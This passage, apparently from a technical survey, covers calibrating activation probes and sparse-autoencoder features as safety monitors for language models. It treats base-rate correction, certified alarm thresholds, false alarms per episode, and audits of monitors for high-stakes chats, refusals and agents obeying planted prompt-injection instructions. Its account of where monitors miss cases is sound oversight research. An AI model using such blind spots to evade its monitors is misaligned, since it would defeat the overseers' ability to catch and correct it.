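|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Correcting for a low base rate magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. If a probe gives a score of 0.99 on balanced data when the right value is 0.95, the calibration gap in that bin is only 0.04. At a base rate of 1%, the same error produces a probability of 50% instead of 16%. Telling 0.99 from 0.95 requires a calibration set with hundreds of cases in that part of the scale, because the difference is only between 1 and 5 negatives in every 100 cases. A low average ECE on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence that a probe's probabilities will be usable for a rare property.

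*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses probes on a video-language model's activations to predict whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The researchers set the scale on a pool in which half the cases were ready for an answer. Without a correction, the probe scored 3,093 of 3,913 cases above 0.9 in a deployment set where far fewer were ready. Across seven sets with base rates of 13% to 29%, the original cut-off was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best one, and eight labelled videos were enough to close 93% of that gap. But even the best cut-off was at most 2.8 points more accurate than answering "not ready" every time. On balanced sets, where no correction was needed, using the eight labels reduced accuracy.

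An auditor who doesn't know the base rate can try to estimate it from unlabelled cases. The auditor guesses a base rate, corrects every probability for it, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), most of the text classifiers had their lowest calibration error under changed class shares when a version of temperature scaling with added constants was followed by this procedure. The estimate is fragile when the property is rare, because at a base rate of 1%, an error of one percentage point in the average is as large as the base rate itself.

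The correction assumes that only the proportion of positive cases has changed, and that the cases within each class still look like those in the calibration set. Users can also misread a corrected probability. The 8% in the example may look low, but it is eight times the base rate. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a detector for a rare heart condition, warns that a user who sees a single-digit percentage may dismiss a recording that needs review, and recommends showing the recording's rank instead.

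### High-stakes interactions: curves that differ by dataset

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on layer 31 activations of Llama-3.3-70B for about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and half the cases in each test set were high-stakes. The best probes ranked the cases well, with an average AUROC above 0.91.

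McKenzie and colleagues checked calibration by grouping cases by score and plotting the share of each group that was high-stakes against the predicted probability. The curve for a perfectly calibrated probe follows the diagonal. Most of the curves lay above it, so high-stakes cases were more common than the probes predicted. The error varied by dataset and was largest for MTS Dialog, a set of conversations between doctors and patients, and for a set of posts about mental health. MTS Dialog has only 86 test cases, so chance may explain much of its irregular curve. The mental health set has 540, and the probes also ranked its cases poorly. The researchers suspect that the probes never properly learned what "high-stakes" means in those posts. Since a score of 0.5 did not mark the most doubtful cases, they sent the cases nearest the median score to a stronger monitor.

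These probes can overestimate the stakes in deployment even though their scores are too low on the balanced test data. Suppose 80% of test cases with a score of 0.6 are high-stakes. If only 5% of real conversations are high-stakes, the odds fall from 4 to 0.21, and the right probability is 17%, far below the score. The researchers also removed conversations that GPT-4o classified as ambiguous, so the curves don't show how the probes score the borderline cases in real traffic.

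### Medical answers in four styles

Mishra and colleagues changed the style of writing while keeping the facts the same. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and paired each one once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair as textbook prose, as a patient's question, as an abbreviated clinical note and as colloquial internet writing. The researchers trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions. The other 100 questions gave 200 test cases in each style, half of them with correct answers. The researchers fit the rescalings on half of the held-out data and tested them on the other half.

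The table gives the ECE. The four model columns use the raw scores on all 200 cases. The last three columns average over the models and use only the test half, about 100 cases, so the raw average there differs from the average of the four model columns.

| Style | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average, raw | Average, Platt | Average, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
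| Textbook | 0.268 | 0.224 | 0.194 | 0.199 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.263 | 0.265 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.297 | 0.341 | 0.376 | 0.331 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.270 | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

The raw scores are badly calibrated even in the style the probes were trained on. Platt scaling lowers the overall average from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression lowers it only to 0.234, as expected of a flexible method fitted to about 100 cases.

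Mishra and colleagues point out that after Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style has an ECE below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. That standard is too strict for a test of this size. With 100 cases in ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of roughly 0.08 to 0.10. The textbook style's ECE of 0.086 is therefore about as good as this test could show, but the other three styles probably still have some real calibration error.

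A change of style badly damages calibration because it moves the probes' best cut-offs. Each test set is balanced, so the best cut-off lies roughly where a correct and a wrong answer are equally likely, and a calibrated probability there would be about 0.5. For Llama-3-8B, the best cut-off was a raw score of 0.64 in textbook prose, 0.97 in patients' questions and 0.04 in colloquial writing. These estimates are rough because each comes from only 200 cases, but the other models showed similar swings. No single rescaling can turn both 0.97 and 0.04 into 0.5 and still be useful in between. One fitted on textbook prose would give probabilities that are far too high for wrong answers in patients' questions and far too low for correct answers in colloquial writing. The ranking suffered much less, with AUROC falling by about 0.10 on average from 0.78.

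It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers fitted a new rescaling for each style or reused the textbook one, so the Platt column can't show how well a rescaling transfers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests this directly on models that classify satellite images. A temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE under heavy cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403.

One possible remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble deployment. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this works only if the calibration data cover the kinds of input found in deployment and the same input has the same chance of a positive label in both. A calibration set of textbook prose contains no colloquial questions to give more weight to. The developer has to label some and refit at least the constant c, the part of the Platt formula that would change if all the totals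 rose or fell by the same amount.

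## Choosing an alarm threshold for a probe and testing that it holds

To use a probe on live traffic, a developer has to pick a threshold score above which the probe raises an alarm. A person then reviews the conversation, or the system halts the model. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, much of the work and disruption that alarms cause depends on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-positive rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to an analyst, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750.

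A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold with a false-positive rate of 5% lies above all the harmful cases and catches none. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, while the threshold for an alarm with a low false-positive limit depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

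A low ECE doesn't guarantee a good threshold either, because it also averages over all the scores. Rescaling the scores can lower ECE without giving the developer better thresholds to choose from. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 how likely each email was to be phishing, and aimed to flag 1% of legitimate emails. They flagged 4.0% with the raw scores, and the same share after temperature scaling or isotonic regression. Claude had given only 11 different scores, and the cut-off still fell between the same two after rescaling. A threshold based on the ranks of 2,000 legitimate emails flagged 0.8%, but the share of unwanted emails caught fell from 94% to 88%. They met the target with the raw scores of a fine-tuned classifier, which took over a thousand different values, so this failure should be milder for probes, whose scores are continuous.

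### What an alarm interrupts

A false-positive rate can be per token, per model call, per conversation or per task. The right unit is the one at which an alarm has practical consequences. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied an AI agent that holds a secret, such as a password-like token, while another agent presses it for up to 20 rounds to reveal the secret. On each call, a linear probe reads Qwen3-32B's activation at the end of the prompt, before the model produces any output. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asks for the secret.

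On new episodes, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret. In episodes where the agent never gave in, it flagged 5.5% of calls, which is the relevant rate if an alarm sends a single call to a reviewer. But 59% of those episodes had at least one alarm, and this is the relevant rate if an alarm halts the agent.

If a harmless unit contains n independent checks, each with false-positive rate p, the chance of at least one alarm is

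1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per check, this gives 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Harmless episodes in the experiment had a median of 23 scored calls, for which the formula gives 69%. The observed rate was lower because alarms tended to cluster in the same episodes. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the rate per unit can be as low as p, if alarms always coincide, or as high as np, if they never do. A developer therefore can't calculate the rate per unit from the rate per check alone, however many checks they have tested.

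False alarms also add up across monitors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless chats. With any two of them running together, between 1.5% and 1.9% of harmless chats were flagged by at least one monitor.

A developer can avoid the problem by giving each unit one score, the highest among its checks, and setting the threshold on these scores. The unit then raises an alarm exactly when its score exceeds the threshold. However, a threshold that keeps false alarms low can miss many real cases. When Raghav picked a threshold that flagged about one harmless episode in twenty, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. That result is optimistic because Raghav picked the threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off. A threshold picked on the probe's own training episodes flagged 29%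 of harmless test episodes.

### Setting the threshold from harmless units

Suppose a developer has scored m harmless units that were not used to train the probe, and wants at most a share α of future harmless units to raise an alarm. The simplest rule is to set the threshold at the highest of the m scores and raise an alarm only for scores above it.

This fails if all m units happen to have low scores. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless units exceed. The threshold is too low only if every one of the m units scores below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent units the chance of failure is (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this chance at or below δ requires

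m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% rate at 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, and log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4, so the developer needs 59 harmless units.

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The units must be independent, like the cases used for rescaling. Using only the minimum number of units makes the threshold stricter than necessary. On average, 1/(m + 1) of harmless units score above the highest score among m harmless units. With 59 units this is 1.7%, about a third of the rate the developer was willing to accept, so the probe makes fewer detections than it would at the accepted rate.

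With more units, the threshold can move down to the r-th highest score. It is then too low only if fewer than r of the m units score above t, so the developer picks the largest r for which

Σ C(m, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵏ ≤ δ, summing over k from 0 to r − 1

At α = 5%, the threshold can be as low as the second-highest score with 100 harmless units, or the twelfth-highest with 372. The obvious rule is less strict. For 100 units, it would use the sixth-highest score because exactly 5% of the sample lies above it, but the true rate of false alarms would then exceed 5% about 62% of the time.

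Conformal calibration, the rank-based method in *ConformalGuard*, needs fewer units because it offers a weaker guarantee. It keeps the false-positive rate at or below α on average over possible calibration sets. For a 5% rate, 19 units are enough to meet this guarantee. But a developer has only one calibration set, and with 19 units there is a 38% chance that the resulting threshold has a true false-positive rate above 5%.

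None of this limits how many harmful cases the probe misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses probes to predict when a robot will fail at a task. It describes a procedure that applies binomial tests to both missed failures and false alarms, and sets no threshold if none passes.

The last step is to test the fixed threshold on new units. This test measures the detection rate and checks the assumption that future harmless units resemble the calibration ones, which can fail when the traffic changes or when someone trains the target model further. A developer who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results needs a new test set, because the old one has become calibration data. A small test leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain, since even zero alarms among 75 harmless units are compatible with a true false-alarm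 rate of up to 4.8%.

### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied this procedure in four settings, with thresholds certified at 95% confidence for false-positive rates of 5% and 10%. In each setting, Gao compared a text monitor, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. The text monitors used word patterns and, in every setting except the high-stakes one, forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The table gives results for the combined monitors, with the text monitors' detection rates for comparison.

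| What the monitor predicts | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | 5% threshold: false alarms, detected | 10% threshold: false alarms, detected | Detected from text alone (5%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% | 38%, 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% | 61%, 74% |
| An agent will obey an attacker's planted instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% | 5%, 58% |
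| A browser agent will fail at its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

At the 5% threshold, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43) in the high-stakes conversations, which come from the dataset of McKenzie and colleagues. For refusals, detection rose by 11 points and false alarms fell from 4.7% to 2.4%. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points without them. At the 10% threshold the gains were smaller, and the one for high-stakes conversations could be due to chance.

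Monitors with AUROCs around 0.95 missed between a quarter and slightly over a third of cases at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. For the high-stakes conversations, the small calibration set explains some of the misses. With only 69 harmless units, the threshold had to be their highest score, and the monitor's false-alarm rate was less than a seventh of the 5% allowed.

AgentDojo tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. Gao read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after it received such an output, before it acted. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted results by case. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts did. This matches a system that retries tasks and requires a review if any safe attempt raises an alarm. Of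 the 82 test cases, 75 included a safe attempt and 38 an unsafe one, with 31 in both groups.

One probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases, and at the 10% threshold it detected four. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, but it missed so many unsafe cases that both thresholds were nearly useless. The 5% threshold was the second-highest score among the 100 harmless calibration cases, so at least two of those cases scored at least as high as every unsafe attempt in the test.

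The study's main probe, which read only the last token of the prompt, had the opposite problem. At the threshold set for 10% false alarms, it caught 20 of the 38 unsafe cases but raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 harmless ones, or 18.7%. The text monitor and the combined monitor each raised 15, or 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have raised 14 or more false alarms less than 0.2% of the time. The harmless cases must therefore have differed between the two sets, even though both sets used the same benchmark, agent and code, and only the user tasks were new.

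These results rest on few cases. Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance and labels the test insufficiently supported because it has 38. Zero detections out of 38 are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The results also depend heavily on the choice of unit. With one attempt per case, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% threshold ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts it used. The AgentDojo test covers one attack and one layer of one model, and the four settings are not a random sample, so we can't estimate from this audit how often probes fail as alarms.

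ST-WebAgentBench provided 23 independent harmless calibration units, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% false-positive rate. The audit therefore set no threshold there and did not count the resulting absence of alarms as a false-positive rate of zero.

The audit also found that the probe with the best AUROC can be a worse alarm. Retraining the refusal probe to rank harmful cases above the highest-scoring harmless ones lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% threshold from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory and came from test data that Gao had already examined. A version aimed at the 5% threshold reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

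### Moving a threshold to other traffic

A large calibration set gives a precise threshold, but only for similar traffic. Karne calibrated four text classifiers and three monitors that read Gemma-4-31B's activations on 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Each threshold flagged 1% of these messages, with a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, after the same filtering for harmful content. The two sets differ in their share of English messages (46% in WildChat and 79% in LMSYS), and 28% of the LMSYS messages contain placeholders for personal details.

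Thresholds that flag 1% of LMSYS messages flag only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat messages, so a developer who expects both kinds of traffic could use the stricter LMSYS thresholds, but these miss more harmful requests. Karne tested the monitors on 344 harmful requests that Gemma refuses when worded bluntly but answers when worded more softly. A linear probe missed 270 of them with its WildChat threshold and 326 with its LMSYS threshold. Its AUROC on indirectly worded requests was 0.91.

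Thresholds transfer even less well between domains. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe from examples of rule violations and unsafe content in several datasets, then tested it on held-out datasets. The probe ranked cases better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.73, but thresholds carried over from other domains gave false-positive rates of 77% to 94%. Some of these false positives come from the weak ranking, since a probe with that AUROC will usually raise many false alarms at any threshold low enough to catch nearly all violations.

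### Probes at production scale

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report false-positive rates for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose one threshold using short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. On test data, the probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 1.2% of ordinary coding requests within very long prompts. The rate rose to 6.7% on legitimate cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, and to 11.5% on longer conversations about security. The published rates for these conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that 11.5% means 7 out of 61 and that the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. A company whose customers work in security would see a false-positive rate well above 0.7%.

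The very long prompts, which average over 900,000 tokens, also show how false alarms accumulate within a single text. One design, which adds up the highest token score from each of 20 learned scoring rules, flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of the very long ones. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that first averages scores within windows of ten tokens, so one unusual token has less effect.

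*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange, using a moving average over tokens to suppress isolated spikes. If the score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe's 5.5% alarm rate is tolerable because each alarm triggers only a second automatic check, not a refusal.

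These are shares of all traffic, since nobody labelled the exchanges as harmful or harmless. But false alarms can't outnumber refusals, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, the system wrongly refuses at most about 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

In the same work, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems, built from text classifiers without a probe, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Both systems refused a smaller share of production traffic, one 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

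## Measuring how often a sparse feature activation misleads

A developer can turn a probe's score into a probability or an alarm because someone chose the property in advance and supplied labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from unlabelled activations, and someone later guesses what each feature responds to and names it. If a feature named "deception" has an activation of 7, the name can mislead because the guess may be wrong, and the number can mislead because it measures how much the SAE used the feature to reconstruct the model's activation, not how likely deception is.

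### Where the 7 comes from

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They first multiplied every activation by one constant, chosen so that the average squared length of an activation equals its number of dimensions. Training then minimised the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

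Here x is the rescaled activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, fᵢ is the raw value of feature i, and dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The reported feature activation is fᵢ‖dᵢ‖. If the penalty used fᵢ alone, the SAE could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, halving the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

All of these choices affect the number, so another team could get a different one from the same model and text. If the constant were 0.5, an activation of 7 would correspond to 14 in the model's own units. The penalty strength λ was 5, which lowers a lone feature's value by 2.5 under the formula given earlier (f = a − λ/2), so an activation of 7 would stand for an amount of 9.5.

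The range also differs between features within one SAE. An activation of 7 can be close to the maximum for one feature and ordinary for another. This is why, when Templeton and colleagues force a feature to be active to see how the model's behaviour changes, they set it to a multiple of its own maximum, such as ten times for a feature about the Golden Gate Bridge. But dividing by the maximum doesn't produce a probability either. The SAE's training loss doesn't refer to concepts, so when a feature is at half its maximum, the concept may be present 95% of the time or 5% of the time.

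### The label is a separate hypothesis

Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a name based on the texts where a feature is most active is only correlational. It describes the contexts in which the feature appears but doesn't show how the model would behave differently without it.

One of Templeton and colleagues' features shows how much testing a label can need. The feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python function, which suggests the label "typos". It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so "typos in code" fits better. The researchers settled on "errors in code" because the feature was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs, where nothing is misspelt. When they forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message.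 When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced. Few features are tested this thoroughly, and the researchers say they still have not established that this one covers every kind of code error.

For safety work, the most important distinction is between a model processing text about a behaviour and engaging in that behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking, but they warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature labelled "deception" could be active because the model is reading a crime novel.

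Some features may not represent a concept that a label could name. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to work out which output tokens each feature makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". That share depends on cut-offs which Liu and Deng set at the median of a single layer, so the other three quarters aren't necessarily meaningless. Features can also affect the model's attention patterns, which a list of output tokens doesn't show.

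A user who relies on the label can therefore make three kinds of error. The feature can fire (have an activation above zero) when the concept is absent, the concept can be present without the feature firing, or the label can name the wrong concept. Two rates measure the first two:

precision = share of firings in which the concept is present

sensitivity = share of cases of the concept in which the feature fires

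Interpretability papers often call the first of these "specificity", which in medicine means the share of healthy people who test negative. A wrong label can lower either rate. If a feature responds to the history of monuments but is labeled "tourist attractions", it will seem to miss most beaches. If it is labeled "Angkor Wat", its activations on the pyramids will look like false positives.

### Weak activations and false alarms

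Templeton and colleagues measured precision for four features with simple labels, including the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations nearly always matched the label, but the match got worse as activations weakened. For example, the bridge feature activated more weakly on other monuments and San Francisco landmarks.

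They suggest several explanations. The activation's strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, in which case a weak activation means the model is unsure. The feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, directions that aren't quite perpendicular may interfere with each other, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that is noticeable only at low activations. The activation would resemble a confidence only under the first explanation, and we can't distinguish between the explanations using the ratings.

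*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that most activations are weak. By Anthropic's own ratings, the bridge feature typically fires on text irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had argued that weak activations matter less because the largest ones influence the model's behaviour most, and that rounding small values down to zero can improve precision without much damage to the reconstruction. These positions are compatible, because someone steering the model with a feature can mostly ignore its weak activations, even though a search of a million transcripts for any activation above zero will return mostly irrelevant text.

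### Concepts that the feature misses

The examples used to name a feature are all texts on which it fires, so they can't show what it misses. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but they had no rigorous measure of sensitivity.

The first larger test, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), checked whether features fire on text about the concepts they are labeled with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated each concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The bridge appeared too rarely to test. For the other three concepts, the feature did not fire anywhere in most snippets rated 9 or 10. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about axon growth in the central nervous system, nor did the tourist attractions feature fire on a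 description of Angkor Wat. Other features fired on more of the snippets, though some of them were hard to interpret. Anthropic concluded that several features may together represent a broad topic, and presented the results as preliminary.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which a feature fires, asked it for ten similar texts, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of new texts that made it fire. Sensitivity was high for most features. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. But of 1,347 features whose activations were easy to predict from a written description, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth.

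Some of these low scores are due to chance, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would score 0.5 or lower only about once in 600 tests, but one with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would do so about once in 30. Few of the low scores are due to texts that imitated the real examples poorly. Human raters who compared the failed texts with real examples called 79% of them indistinguishable, and they said the same of 83% of further real examples. The averages are probably too favourable, because Tian and colleagues tested only features that fire often enough to provide 15 examples and still fire when those examples are shortened. This excluded 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature SAEs.

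The two tests seem to disagree, since most of Anthropic's features failed and most of Tian and colleagues' passed. The tests used different models and SAEs, but overly broad labels probably explain part of the difference. A feature can respond reliably to texts like its examples and still miss most of what a label like "brain sciences" covers. In Tian and colleagues' early trials, adding an automatic description to GPT-4.1-mini's instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which suggests the same problem.

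Rewording alone can also stop a feature from firing. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies rare features in Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k largest values. When such a feature fired on a text, it also fired on a paraphrase of that text 69% of the time, and on a paraphrase of an unrelated text 45% of the time. A change to the SAE raised the rate for matching paraphrases to 75.5%, but it also raised the rate for unrelated ones to 51%, so most of the gain came from features firing more often regardless of the text.

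### Absorption: a specific feature silences a general one

The sparsity penalty itself causes some misses. The main example in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) is a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe correctly detects its first letter. A second feature, specific to "short", fires instead.

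To see why training favours this, suppose the activation on "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Two separate features can rebuild it with a value of 1 each, at a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum needs a value of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the single feature gives the lower loss. The "starts with S" feature must then be zero on "short", or the SAE would add its direction twice. A Top-K SAE has no such penalty, but the merged feature frees one of the k places.

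Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE's general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. It therefore missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the general feature, but it was correct every time it fired, so examples of it firing would not have revealed the problem. When the two features occurred independently, the SAE recovered both perfectly.

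In the real SAE, the "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main feature's is. But the "short" feature activates on "short" about five times as strongly as the main feature usually activates, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" information. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's tendency to name the right letter. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the feature, removing the feature had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the information missing from the main feature's activation.

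Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. They measure its rate as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number the probe gets right. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in those that keep fewer features active. It is probably an underestimate, because a case counts only if the main feature is zero and one other feature clearly dominates. Similarly, a general "deception" feature may be zero on a form of deception that is common enough in the SAE's training data to have its own feature.

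"Absorption" also refers to the opposite case, in which a general feature replaces the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as "fruit" with k members present at once, each differing from the shared direction by α. The SAE can use k separate features, with a penalty of λ each, or one shared feature, with a penalty of λ plus a reconstruction error of about α² per member. The two totals are equal at λ = α²k / (k − 1). With α = 0.5, the shared feature gives the lower total above λ = 0.5 for two members and above 0.33 for four. A user would then see "fruit" fire but couldn't tell which fruits were present.

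### Precision and sensitivity when the features are known

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so it is hard to separate the SAE's mistakes from the label's. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 directions present at a time. Some directions occur only with a more general one, as in the absorption example. It trains SAEs with 4,096 features on these activations and matches each SAE feature to the known direction closest to its own, so no person or language model has to guess a label. It counts any activation above zero as a detection.

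The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, where F1 is 2PS / (P + S) for precision P and sensitivity S, and a perfect score is 1. Letting more features be active at once raised sensitivity and lowered precision. The earlier first-letter experiments showed the same trade-off, so a user who picks an SAE from a published set also picks a balance between missed cases and false alarms, often without knowing it.

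Logistic probes trained on the same artificial activations reached an F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a sensitivity of 0.968. Unlike the SAEs, they were trained with the correct labels. Their average AUROC was 0.9999, but about one in fifty of their detections was false because most of the features are rare.

The benchmark suits SAEs because its activations really are sums of fixed directions, as the SAE method assumes. But it is also difficult, because an SAE with 4,096 features has to mix some of the 16,384 directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic, since language models probably represent far more concepts than any SAE has features. The results also show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its features are poor. One design, which chooses its active features one after another for each activation, had the lowest reconstruction error and some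 of the worst detection scores.

### Estimating precision for each activation range

To find out what a 7 means for a particular feature, an auditor has to label some texts. The procedure is to divide the feature's activations into ranges, sample texts from each range, and count how many contain the concept. If the labelled texts come from a test set in which the concept is more common than in deployment, the result also needs the same base-rate correction as a probe's score. If the base rate in deployment is π, and a share s of positive texts and a share e of negative texts have activations in the range, then

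chance that the concept is present = πs / (πs + (1 − π)e)

If a feature fires on 90% of positive texts and 0.5% of negative ones, 99.4% of its firings on a balanced test set are correct. If the concept appears in 0.1% of real texts, the formula gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.004995), so only about 15% of firings are correct. The table splits the same feature's activations at 5, using made-up proportions for 100,000 texts.

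| Activation | Texts with the concept | Texts without it | Chance that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Above 0, up to 5 | 30 | 480 | 6% |
| 0 | 10 | 99,400 | 0.01% |
| Any above 0 | 90 | 500 | 15% |

An activation of 7 on this feature now means a 75% chance, and a 3 means 6%. At a base rate of 10%, the same two activation ranges would mean 99.7% and 87%, so these probabilities don't apply to traffic with a different base rate. They don't apply to other features either, so the auditor has to repeat the labelling for each one.

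Sampling firings from live traffic is usually better than correcting test-set results. If 75 of 100 sampled activations above 5 are correct, the 95% interval for the share that are correct is about 65% to 83%, which already reflects the base rate. Finding 100 such activations takes about 125,000 texts, but only the 100 need labels. Correcting test-set results requires an estimate of e for the top range, where e is 0.02% in this example. A test set with 2,000 negative texts would probably have none in that range, and the formula would then give a 100% probability that an activation is correct.

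Live sampling is a poor way to measure sensitivity. Only 1 in about 10,000 texts with an activation of zero contains the concept, so labelling 1,000 of them would probably turn up nothing. The auditor needs to get positive texts elsewhere, either by having them written, as Tian and colleagues did, or by having a language model search a large collection for them, as Anthropic did. Written examples may be too similar to the ones already known. Texts found by searching are more representative, but for a rare concept the language model's false positives can outnumber the real cases.

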